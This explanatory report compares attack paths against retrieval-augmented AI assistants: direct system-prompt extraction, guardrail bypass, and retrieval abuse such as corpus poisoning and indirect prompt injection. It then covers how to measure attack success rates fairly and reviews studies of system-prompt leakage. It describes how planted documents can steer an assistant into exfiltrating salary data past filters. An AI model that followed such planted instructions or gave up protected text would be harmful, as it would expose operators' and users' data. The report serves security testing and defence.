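# Comparing direct extraction, guardrail bypass and retrieval abuse as attack paths against RAG assistants

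## What are the three attack paths against a RAG assistant?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced in 2020, is a method of building question-answering software. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a large language model writes an answer from them. The model's training data stops at some date and excludes a company's internal files, so retrieval supplies recent and private material without retraining. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) cites industry reports that put enterprise use of RAG above 50% in 2024, up from 31% the year before.

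A RAG assistant consists of a knowledge base of documents, a retriever that selects passages from it, and a generator, which is the language model that writes the answer. An attacker can target it in three ways. Direct extraction means asking the assistant, in one's own session, for text it should withhold. Guardrail bypass means getting a response that a filter or other dedicated check should have blocked. Retrieval abuse means defeating the rules on which documents reach the model, either by reading forbidden documents or by planting new ones. These attacks require different access and different fixes, so a tester who reports only that "the assistant leaked" omits most of what a developer needs.

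A hypothetical company has an assistant for its staff. The assistant's knowledge base holds 1,000 documents, such as policies, manuals and project records. Fifty are restricted, including a salary table that only the personnel department may read. The assistant also indexes a shared folder to which any employee can add files. This setup is ordinary and resembles the enterprise knowledge system that Ward and Harguess use in their threat analysis.

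### How a question travels through the pipeline

Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant how much parental leave the company grants. Before she types anything, the software has already collected the documents (ingestion), extracted their text and split it into chunks, typically a few paragraphs long. An embedding model has turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and a vector database has stored the results. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) separates collection from the later preparation because outside material, possibly an attacker's, enters at collection, whereas preprocessing and indexing handle what is already inside. Splitting the text also creates a risk, because a chunk keeps the access rights of its source file only if the developer copies them across.

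When the question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares its vector with the document vectors. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) writes this step as R(q, D) → D_q, where the retriever R takes a question q and a knowledge base D and returns D_q, the k documents most similar to the question. Many systems then add a reranker. In the pipeline that *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) formalises, the retriever scores every document in the collection and the reranker reorders only the best n. A planted document must therefore rank high enough with both the retriever and the reranker to reach the generator.

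The application next assembles the prompt. Arzanipour and colleagues describe the generator's input as q′ = (q, D_q), the question and the retrieved documents, and the answer as y = G(q′). A deployed assistant also puts a system prompt in front, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The generator therefore receives one continuous sequence of text written by the operator, the user and whoever wrote the documents. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that assembly treats all retrieved text alike and offers no inherent protection against malicious instructions in it. Nouyep and colleagues place a trust boundary at this point for the same reason, and place their other one where outside documents enter.

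Guardrails can include a filter that inspects the question before retrieval, a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) that inspects the finished answer, and training by the generator's developer to refuse certain requests. In the last step, release, the application displays the answer, perhaps with working links and images, or passes it to a tool that sends an email or updates a record. Display and tool use determine how far the damage spreads, but they are not a fourth path, because an attacker who doesn't control the application can reach them only through the question or the documents.

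### Who can write where, and what is worth protecting

The operator writes the system prompt, chooses the model and sets the access rules. Users write questions, which normally affect only their own sessions. A document's author can affect other users' sessions, because the text can enter the session of anyone whose question retrieves it. In the staff assistant, every employee is both a user and a potential author.

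That combination is common. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* lists the settings where an outsider or minor contributor can influence a knowledge base: forums and collaborative documents, scraped web content, and systems where several tenants contribute to one store. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a realistic attacker as someone who can write to the database but cannot read all of it or delete from it. The shared folder fits this description closely, because an employee can add a file to it without having access to the 50 restricted documents.

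Ward and Harguess also distinguish outsiders from insiders. An outsider first has to learn about the system and find an upload route or another legitimate channel. An employee or contractor can skip those stages and go straight to planting malicious content. An insider can also be unwitting and upload a compromised document in good faith. For example, an employee who saves a supplier's brochure in the shared folder may unknowingly add an outsider's instructions to the knowledge base.

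Attackers also differ in their access to the model and their prior knowledge, the two properties Arzanipour and colleagues use to classify them. A black-box attacker can only send questions and observe answers, whereas a white-box attacker can inspect at least part of the model's internals, such as retriever weights or document embeddings. Either kind may have some prior knowledge of the training data or the documents, or none. An ordinary employee of the invented company is a black-box attacker with good prior knowledge, because they have legitimate access to 950 of the documents. An engineer with access to the model server is a white-box attacker. Neither property covers whether the attacker can add a document, which planting requires.

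Four things in the assistant deserve protection:

- **Instructions.** The system prompt may reveal business rules, or worse, credentials that a careless developer put there. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, includes it under "hidden context" in its 2026 list of risks, along with tool descriptions and policy text. As SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports, OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover such text and to keep secrets out of it.
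- **Documents.** Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define protected knowledge as stored content that may support an answer but that a policy forbids the system to reveal beyond set limits. Average pay by grade might be a permissible answer from the salary table for some askers, and individual rows not. Their definition of disclosure includes reconstruction, so an attacker who pieces the rows together from many harmless-looking answers has still obtained them.
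- **Other users' data.** These include uploaded files and stored conversations, and one customer's documents where several customers share a database.
- **Correct answers.** Colleagues act on what the assistant tells them about expenses or safety procedures. An attacker may want a false answer, or may want the assistant to refuse legitimate questions.

### Defining each path by the control it defeats

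Attacks with the same outcome can have very different causes, so the definitions are based on the control that the attacker has to defeat. The operator can also switch that control on or off, or repair it.

| Path | Control the attacker defeats | Access the attacker needs | Example in the staff assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction | The model's instruction to keep something back | A session of one's own | An employee obtains the system prompt by asking |
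| Guardrail bypass | A dedicated filter, classifier or trained refusal | Usually a session of one's own | An employee obtains the system prompt although an output filter looks for it |
| Retrieval abuse: reaching | The rules on whose questions may draw on which documents | A session of one's own | An employee outside personnel obtains rows of the salary table |
| Retrieval abuse: planting | The rules on what may enter the knowledge base | A way to add or alter a document | A file in the shared folder changes the expense rules that colleagues receive |

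In direct extraction, the attacker asks the assistant to reveal its system prompt or passages that the retriever has legitimately fetched for them. The only obstacle is an instruction in the system prompt, or sometimes just the operator's assumption that the prompt will stay hidden. The generator processes that instruction together with the attacker's request, and nothing outside the generator enforces it.

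A guardrail is deliberately built to stop a request or an answer, whether it is a configured filter, a trained classifier or a refusal trained into the generator. It may be meant to prevent disclosure, but also other outcomes such as abusive text and instructions for doing harm. "Jailbreaking" mostly refers to guardrail bypass. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* uses the term for inputs that make a model disregard its safety protocols entirely.

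Retrieval abuse comes in two forms, which occur at the same stage of the pipeline but otherwise have little in common. One form, reaching, is a failure of access control. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes a database shared by several groups, in which a query from one group returns another group's material. OWASP recommends a permission-aware database, which returns only what the asker's group may see. If the staff assistant's index has lost the restriction on the salary table, a plainly worded question about pay may be enough to retrieve salaries.

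An attacker can also poison the corpus by planting a document that the retriever selects and that changes the answers other people get. Xu and colleagues use an attack named PoisonedRAG to illustrate the two conditions for success: the planted passages must be retrievable for the chosen question, and they must steer the answer. A document has no effect if it never ranks among the top results, however persuasive it is, or if the generator ignores it, even when it ranks first.

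Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in retrieved content, and the model then follows them as if a user or the operator had given them. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary prompt injection by its point of entry, since the instruction arrives through retrieval and the user's question can be innocent. OWASP gives the example of a job applicant who hides white-on-white text in a résumé, directing a screening system to recommend the candidate.

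Corpus poisoning and indirect injection overlap. A file in the shared folder that states a false reimbursement limit poisons the corpus but contains no instruction. A file that tells the generator to ignore the official policy poisons the corpus and injects an instruction. Indirect injection can also come from a live web page that an assistant consults once and never stores, while a poisoned document can keep affecting sessions until somebody removes it from the knowledge base.

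Planting a document in a shared folder breaks a rule even though every employee may add files there, because that permission covers only genuine work documents. The operator has relied on colleagues to respect this rule without enforcing it, so it is easy to defeat. It is still the control that the attack bypasses, and an operator who wants to stop the attack has to strengthen it.

### Cases near the boundaries

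If an employee runs a script that asks the assistant thousands of times to copy out passages, and obtains most of the 950 unrestricted documents, the attack is direct extraction. He was already allowed to open each document, so the script overcame at most an instruction against copying documents wholesale. If he obtains even one row of the restricted salary table, the attack is retrieval abuse. Xu and colleagues instead treat both cases as part of a single attack surface, the exfiltration of knowledge, and distinguish them by scope: recovering a known record or recovering unknown content in aggregate. Their division suits measuring how much leaked, while classifying attacks by the asker's access rights shows whether the operator should fix permissions.

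In a harder variant, the developer lets the retriever fetch everything for everyone and tells the assistant in the system prompt not to discuss salaries with staff outside personnel. An employee persuades the assistant to answer anyway. This is retrieval abuse first, because the retrieval rule had already failed when it let the salary table into the context of this employee's session. Direct extraction follows, because the employee then overcame an instruction. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2026 guidance also warns against relying on hidden context alone to enforce authorisation.

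An attacker can sometimes learn that a document exists without seeing any of its text, which security researchers call membership inference. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant whose answers reveal whether a particular patient's record is in the store. If a restricted document shaped an answer given to someone not allowed to read it, the retrieval rules failed, even though none of its text leaked. There is little to protect if the user is allowed to read the document.

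Whether an attack counts as direct extraction or guardrail bypass depends on which checks are active. If an employee asks for the system prompt and receives it, the attack is direct extraction when no output filter is on, but a guardrail bypass when the same request gets the text past a filter. A test record that omits the active checks therefore cannot be used to classify the attack as either one or to compare success rates fairly.

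A tester who meets a refusal often cannot tell whether the generator was following the system prompt or had been trained to decline such requests. Only the system prompt counts as an instruction under these definitions. Repeating the request without the instruction gives some evidence, though a model's training and instructions can interact. If the cause is still unclear, the accurate label is "refusal of unknown origin".

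A scanner that inspects files before they enter the knowledge base resembles a guardrail, but it is part of the retrieval rules because it controls what can enter the context. A guardrail is a check that stops a request or an answer. The distinction matters little to an attacker, but it helps testers report a weak upload scanner and a weak answer filter as separate findings.

Many realistic attacks use more than one path. For example, suppose an employee plants a file with hidden instructions in the shared folder. A personnel officer later asks a question that retrieves both this file and the salary table. The generator follows the hidden instructions and writes salary figures into a message, which a tool sends outside the company, past a filter meant to catch personal data. Planting came first and guardrail bypass second. Reaching played no part because the officer was allowed to read the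 table, so better document permissions for the officer would not have helped. Xu and colleagues give each published attack a primary label based on the earliest point at which it acts, and secondary labels for the rest. This works well for counting papers, but an operator repairing an application needs to know the full sequence before deciding which part failed.

### How other schemes sort the same attacks

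Most practitioners will have seen these attacks listed by impact. Palo Alto Networks, in a taxonomy from its Unit 42 research group, names four categories: goal hijacking, guardrail bypass, information leakage and infrastructure attack. It lists techniques, such as social engineering and knowledge poisoning, separately. An impact list helps someone explain to management what could go wrong, but it is less useful to the person fixing the assistant, because attacks with the same impact can need very different repairs. A leaked system prompt and a leaked salary table are both information leakage, but the operator fixes the first by removing secrets from the prompt and the second by enforcing permissions in the index.

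The term "guardrail bypass" can mislead readers who compare reports, because Unit 42 counts system-prompt rules as guardrails, along with model training and input monitors. An employee who talks the assistant out of a system-prompt rule has therefore bypassed a guardrail by Unit 42's definition and carried out a direct extraction by the definitions above. Unit 42's list also covers attacks that exhaust computing resources or run code on the operator's machines, which the three paths mostly leave out.

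OWASP's Top 10 covers the three attack paths across several entries. The 2026 edition, published in August, ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second, data and model poisoning fifth, hidden context exposure eighth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection can occur on all three paths because OWASP's term includes direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking. The ranking reflects general concern more than the risks to any one application. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a practitioner vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one-quarter, and prompt injection would have dropped off the list on incidents alone. Invicti attributes the low incident count to defensive effort.

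Academic surveys come closer to a scheme based on controls. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to harm and defences by pipeline stage, on the ground that mitigation depends on where a system can intervene. Xu and colleagues go further by pairing each attack surface with a layer of defence at the same point. But they cover only risks that external knowledge creates or amplifies. This excludes attacks that work through the user's prompt alone, such as ordinary jailbreaks and most attempts to extract the system prompt, which a team testing a whole assistant also has to deal with.

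The restriction also affects which attacks the RAG literature covers best. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 concern poisoning before retrieval, 16 concern extracting private knowledge, five concern manipulating the retrieval step, and one mainly concerns exploiting retrieved context. Nouyep and colleagues also found threats concentrated at ingestion, based on 43 publications. Evidence on system-prompt extraction and guardrails has to come largely from research on language models in general, often from tests without a retriever.

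## When can success rates for different attack paths be compared?

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that a judge counts as successful. A goal is the outcome an attacker wants, such as learning a colleague's salary, and an attempt is one try at reaching it. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain text, or another language model. Researchers studying the three attack paths differ in what they count and how they judge success, so their rates can differ widely even when the attacks are equally effective.

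Counting goals instead of attempts can by itself change the success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants tried to get injected instructions past 13 models. They made over 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. But participants broke every model at least once, so for an operator who only wants to know whether anyone can get through, the same data give a success rate of 100%.

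### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a clinical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Doctors want to know about future patients, so they use these rates to estimate survival in the wider population under each treatment. If the 65% were for two-year survival and the 40% for three-year survival, nobody would accept the comparison, however many patients took part. An attack success rate (ASR) is also an estimate, of the probability that an attack succeeds across some wider set of cases, and the tester has to specify that set.

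Chouldechova and colleagues define this probability by three things. The success criteria determine which responses count as successful attacks. In the staff assistant, for example, the tester must decide whether a salary rounded to the nearest thousand is a leak. The goal distribution describes what attackers want and how often they want it. The attack conditions cover the attacker's access, knowledge, tools and number of attempts. If any of the three changes, the ASR estimates a different quantity.

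A fair comparison needs conceptual coherence, meaning the two quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning the measured rates reflect those quantities. More data cannot supply either one, because even a very large sample can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Attack conditions include how much the attacker has prepared. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes its tests of an assistant that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack hijacked the assistant in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on the others, where the best one succeeded in 81% of cases. The gap still matters for comparing attack paths, even though the model is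 old, because if a tester spends a week refining planted documents and an hour on direct requests, the difference between the two success rates partly reflects the time spent on each.

Goals can also differ in difficulty. Studies often report that a model is more vulnerable in one risk area than another, although nobody has checked that the test requests are equally hard. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. They accept the comparison if both sets of requests represent what people ask a deployed system, because the rates then describe how the system behaves in use.

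Some test goals are not harmful. Chu and colleagues, in a large comparison of jailbreaks, reported that attacks in the category "Political Activities" succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten requests against OpenAI's usage policy and judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. A tester of the staff assistant would make the same mistake by counting passages from the 950 unrestricted documents as leaked secrets.

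### One attempt against many

The main example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* is a pair of success rates that Huang and colleagues published for two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, scored 0.89, and the older Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) scored 0.31. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. GCG searches for a string of characters to append to the request.

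For each goal, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of search and then generated a single response. The 0.89 therefore estimates how often a response close to the best of 392 succeeds, and the 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds. This report calls these the best-of-k rate and the one-shot rate.

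The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try (p = 0.01), the probability that it works at least once in 392 tries (k = 392) is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The formula applies to one goal at a time. Because goals differ in difficulty, using their average success rate generally won't give the right answer.

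Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per goal under every setting. The one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose with more random settings. They conclude that most of the apparent gain came from combining random settings with many tries.

They also tested repetition alone by sending each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times with very random sampling. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study had scored 0.88 on this model, with about 50 tries per goal, and many of the others had scored below 0.6. The two experiments used different judges, so their results can be compared only roughly. Still, anyone who claims a high best-of-k rate for a sophisticated attack should first show that it beats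 sending the plain request k times.

Repeated attempts also raise success rates for planted instructions. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five hijacking tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Readers have to check each paper's definitions, because researchers use the same terms differently. Chouldechova and colleagues call the best-of-k rate "Top-1", but other researchers use that term for the success of the single best prompt template across all goals. Many papers don't define their ASR clearly, and the code they release often omits the calculation.

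### How judge errors distort the rate

Even when two tests estimate the same quantity, the judge can make the results differ. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. Real successes make up a share a of the attempts, and failures the remaining 1 − a. For single attempts, the expected ASR is therefore

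E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers each break half the time. The judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each system correctly, but it reports a success rate of 0.60 for the first and 0.46 for the second. Its true positive rate is 0.90 on the first system and 0.76 on the second, and its false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.16. The judge is lenient with the first system and strict with the second, which can't be seen from its overall accuracy.

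A tester who knows the error rates can undo the distortion. Multiplying out the formula gives ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a, and solving for a gives

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first system this is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, and for the second it is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, it assumes that the TPR is larger than the FPR, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

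Judge errors distort measured success rates most when successes are rare. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a system that no attack breaks would still show a success rate of 0.30. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use these error rates as their main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and show that such a judge overstates true rates below 0.75 and understates those above it.

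To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of responses that the judge has also assessed. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels narrowed the confidence interval to less than 0.1. The corrected rate in that example is zero, so the interval cannot extend downwards, and a rate in the middle of the range would need more labels for the same width.

Each attack path needs its own labelled sample, because error rates measured on one path may not hold for another. In the example above, correcting the second system with the first system's error rates gives (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 0.27, which is further from the true 0.5 than the uncorrected 0.46 was. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data, with a judge that marked two models' answers to biology questions. TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one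 model and 0.38 for the other. The paper also reports a case in which using shared error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Because the formula divides by TPR − FPR, any mistake in the error rates has a larger effect when the judge is weak. Fiedler's data concern exam questions, but attack paths probably differ more from each other than two models' biology answers do.

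Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose results Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, scored one jailbreak with two different judges. With a rule-based judge, the jailbreak succeeded on 24% of goals for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it succeeded on 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found similar reversals for indirect prompt injection. They tested 19 models as computer-use agents and scored each run in two ways. A language-model judge assessed from the record of the run whether the injected instruction had influenced the agent, while automatic checks looked for concrete traces such as altered credentials. The average ASR was 19.6% with the judge and 15.4% with the checks. GPT-5.4 had a lower ASR than GPT-3.5-Turbo with the judge (12.6% against 16.8%) but a higher one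 with the checks (19.6% against 7.5%). The two methods partly measure different outcomes, since an agent can follow an instruction without causing the intended damage. The judge also tended to miss successful attacks, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate (0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

Judges of harmful text can err in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels for several attacks on four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, one widely used judge correctly classified only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests. This figure is low partly because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals. Accuracy on an ordinary mix of responses would probably be higher.

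False positives inflate best-of-k rates the most. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 50 failed attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported ASR relied on heavy repeated sampling and fell to last place after a correction for false positives.

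A reported rate of zero can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a deployed transaction assistant. If such a judge reports no failures, readers cannot put an upper limit on the true rate without human labels, because the judge may be unable to detect the kinds of failure that occur.

### Why published rates for the three paths don't line up

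Tests of direct extraction usually measure whether the assistant revealed protected text, which a program can often check by comparing strings. Tests of guardrail bypass often use harmful requests, and a judge has to decide whether the response actually helps with them. In retrieval abuse, the attacker may want to cause a false answer, hijack a tool or obtain a restricted document. Because the goals and the ways of judging success differ, a table with one published attack success rate per path would show very little about how the paths themselves compare.

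Definitions of success vary even within retrieval abuse. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) measures the share of queries for which the model follows a planted instruction, as judged by pattern checks and a small classifier. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) counts a query as a success only if the assistant gives the attacker's chosen answer when the malicious document is in the knowledge base but not when it is absent. The run without the document matters when the chosen answer is "Yes", because many questions would get that answer without an attack.

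The attacker's position also differs. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that an indirect attacker must first get the malicious input into the documents. Published ASRs for planted documents are normally measured with the document already in the knowledge base, so they leave out the chance of getting it there.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. For example, anyone measuring toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxicity but different tools for each language. Similarly, a tester can check the chat window for one attack path and a mailbox for another, as long as success means the same thing in both and the tester knows how often each check errs.

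### A common test on the staff assistant

A tester can compare the three paths more fairly on the staff assistant because all three can lead to the same salary table. The tester works on a copy of the assistant and fills the table with invented salaries. Each row also gets a canary, a unique string that lets a program detect a verbatim leak exactly. A canary can look like an ordinary staff number. On every path, the attacker's goal is to obtain one particular row, and the attack succeeds when that row's canary appears somewhere the attacker can read it.

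The tester then sets up the assistant in four ways, because reaching and planting need separate tests.

| Path | What protects the row | Who asks the question | Where the tester looks for the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction | An instruction in the system prompt to give only average pay | The attacker, whose account may draw on the table for averages | The attacker's session |
| Guardrail bypass | The same instruction and an output filter for individual salaries | The attacker, with the same account | The attacker's session |
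| Retrieval abuse: reaching | The permission rule on the table | The attacker, with an ordinary employee's account | The attacker's session |
| Retrieval abuse: planting | The rules on what may enter the shared folder | A personnel officer, after the attacker has added a file | A test mailbox that the attacker can read |

In direct extraction and guardrail bypass, the retriever is allowed to fetch the table, so a leak cannot come from a permission fault. These two set-ups are the easiest pair to interpret because they differ only in the filter. If the success rate is lower with the filter on, and the attacker has had the chance to adapt to the filter, then the filter caused the drop. The generator's own trained refusals stay active in all four set-ups because the operator cannot switch them off.

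Every path gets the same budget. For example, the attacker could have 400 practice attempts on one set of rows, then ten scored attempts on each of 40 other rows. Each scored attempt starts in a new session. In the planting test, an attempt is one added file and one question from the officer, and the tester then deletes the file so it cannot affect later attempts. If the attacker stops changing the method before scoring begins, the 400 scored attempts give the one-shot rate and the 40 rows give the best-of-ten rate, and the tester should publish both.

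The comparison needs two control runs. In the first, the personnel officer asks for each row before any attack. If the canary doesn't come back, perhaps because splitting the text separated it from the salary, a failed attack on that row would prove nothing. In the second, the tester repeats the officer's questions with a harmless file in the shared folder, following the logic of *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. If a canary still reaches the mailbox, the assistant has a leak that the planted instructions did not cause.

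Forty goals give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If none of them succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit assumes the goals are independent, but rows of the same table are so similar that a method that works on one will often work on many, which makes the estimate even rougher.

### What a canary misses

Exact matching almost never produces a false positive, because a model is very unlikely to generate a long random string by chance. Canaries therefore suit best-of-k tests, where false positives would otherwise accumulate. When the FPR is zero, the earlier formula reduces to ASR = TPR × a, so the canary rate can only understate the true rate.

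A success rate based on the marker will understate leakage whenever information leaks without it. The assistant may paraphrase a row, translate it, round the salary or leave out the staff number. An attacker may also infer the figure from a series of yes-or-no questions. Unusual salary amounts help because a program can search for them too, but that search misses rounded or inferred figures. Partial leaks need a graded measure. *LeakDojo* (2026), a benchmark for document leakage, scores an attack's cumulative success over many interactions and the quality of the leaked text.

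These misses can also bias the comparison between paths. An output filter that blocks exact text stops mainly verbatim leaks, so a larger share of the leaks that get past it are paraphrases. Suppose the true success rate is 40% both with and without the filter. If the canary detects 90% of the leaks without the filter and 50% with it, the measured rates are 36% and 20%, and the filter appears to nearly halve the risk even though it has no effect. People should read a random sample of the answers that contain no canary, separately for each path, because labelling only the flagged answers can't reveal the leaks that the canary missed.

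### Differences that remain

Even a well-designed test cannot start every attack path from the same conditions. Planting a file requires write access, which most outsiders lack. A personnel officer must also ask a question that retrieves both the planted file and the salary table, and the assistant needs some way to send the result to the attacker. The officer always asks that question in the test, but in the company the attacker might wait months for it, whereas an attacker who asks the assistant directly can choose when to do so. The ASR for planting therefore measures only how often the attack works once all these conditions hold.

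The salary table also excludes goals that matter on only one path. An employee who plants a false expense limit doesn't need to obtain a canary, so a planting rate of zero in this test would not show whether planting can cause false answers. Testing for false answers requires a different success rule, and that test would leave out direct extraction because it affects only the attacker's own session.

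## How much can an attacker extract simply by asking?

An attacker who can only send questions can try to extract the system prompt and the retrieved documents. The system prompt is in the model's context in every session and stays the same. The retrieved documents change with the question, so an attacker can collect more of them by asking more questions. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. They usually check whether a secret leaked at all from the system prompt, but measure how much leaked from the documents.

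### How often system prompts leak

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) is the widest survey of models. It covers the 363 distinct models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, tried to obtain the code and succeeded with 296 models (82%). The share is 86% after excluding 17 models that were unusable for the test, for instance because they handled only audio.

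A model counted as leaking after a single success, and the agent could change its approach after every refusal. The 82% is therefore a best-of-k result, where k varied by model because the agent stopped once it had the code. For the 50 models that did not reveal the code, Serpa and colleagues claim only that the methods they tried failed.

Plain requests on their own get much less. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, by putting a secret number in their context and asking for it in five blunt ways. The test used four different numbers, for a total of 160 requests, and the models refused all of them. The two results are compatible because each model received only 20 requests and nobody adapted the requests to the refusals. Even with no successes in 20 requests, a model's true one-shot rate could still be as high as 14% at the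 95% confidence level. The test was only a baseline for the paper's main subject, which is leakage that a model never states outright but that a statistical decoder can detect in its other output.

Deployed products also leak their system prompts. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to system-prompt extraction. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users configure with their own instructions. Public collections on GitHub also hold what appear to be the system prompts of more than 30 commercial AI products.

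These results don't measure a RAG assistant directly, because the test had no retriever, tools or conversation memory. The 16-character code also had no meaning, and a model might be less likely to reveal a card number or a password. Still, an instruction to keep the prompt private is an unreliable defense for an operator, since it failed at least once in most of the models on the market.

### Confirming that a leak is real

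A tester who wrote the system prompt can check for a leak by searching the answer for the protected text. Serpa and colleagues searched for their code this way. Like any canary check, the search misses altered or partial copies, so their count of 296 is, if anything, too low.

An outsider who attacks someone else's product has no original to compare the extracted text with. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured consistency. Their automated attacker made up to 20 attempts on each of 41 models, and they scored how similar the answers were when it repeated one approach and when it switched between approaches. They counted an average similarity of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction, and all 41 models reached that threshold.

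Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can generate the same plausible but false instructions every time. Zheng and colleagues also report that 26.8% of the models named the wrong developer, an error unlikely to appear in a faithful copy of a real system prompt. However, they checked one extracted prompt, from a component of the coding tool Claude Code, against text that others had recovered from the software package, and found a similarity of 0.94. The 100% is best read as the share of models that described their instructions consistently.

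In a smaller experiment on four models, the researchers had the original prompts and tested protective wording. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the similarity between the extracted and the real text by only 6.0%. A longer instruction that described known attacks lowered it by 18.4%. These figures measure changes in the quality of the extracted text, so they don't show how many extractions failed altogether.

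Even when a tester has the original prompt, the amount of leakage found depends on the measure used. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports four measures for an older attack on Llama 2, a model from 2023, with a defence switched on. On one of the seven test sets, exact matching found no leaks and substring matching found 1%, but the average similarity in meaning was 0.33, and ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order, gave 0.27. Either some instructions leaked in paraphrase or the answers were only about the same subject as the prompt. To tell which, a tester needs to compare these scores with those of ordinary answers to harmless questions. *The Model's Tell* (2026) tests verbatim and paraphrased leakage as separate scenarios.

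### Whether a leaked system prompt matters

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use it as a security control. According to this guidance, the danger lies in storing secrets in the prompt, such as a database password, or relying on the model to enforce access rules, such as which users may see which records. OWASP adds that attackers can work out most of the prompt's rules anyway by using the application and watching how it responds. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that this entry became "hidden context exposure" in the 2026 edition.

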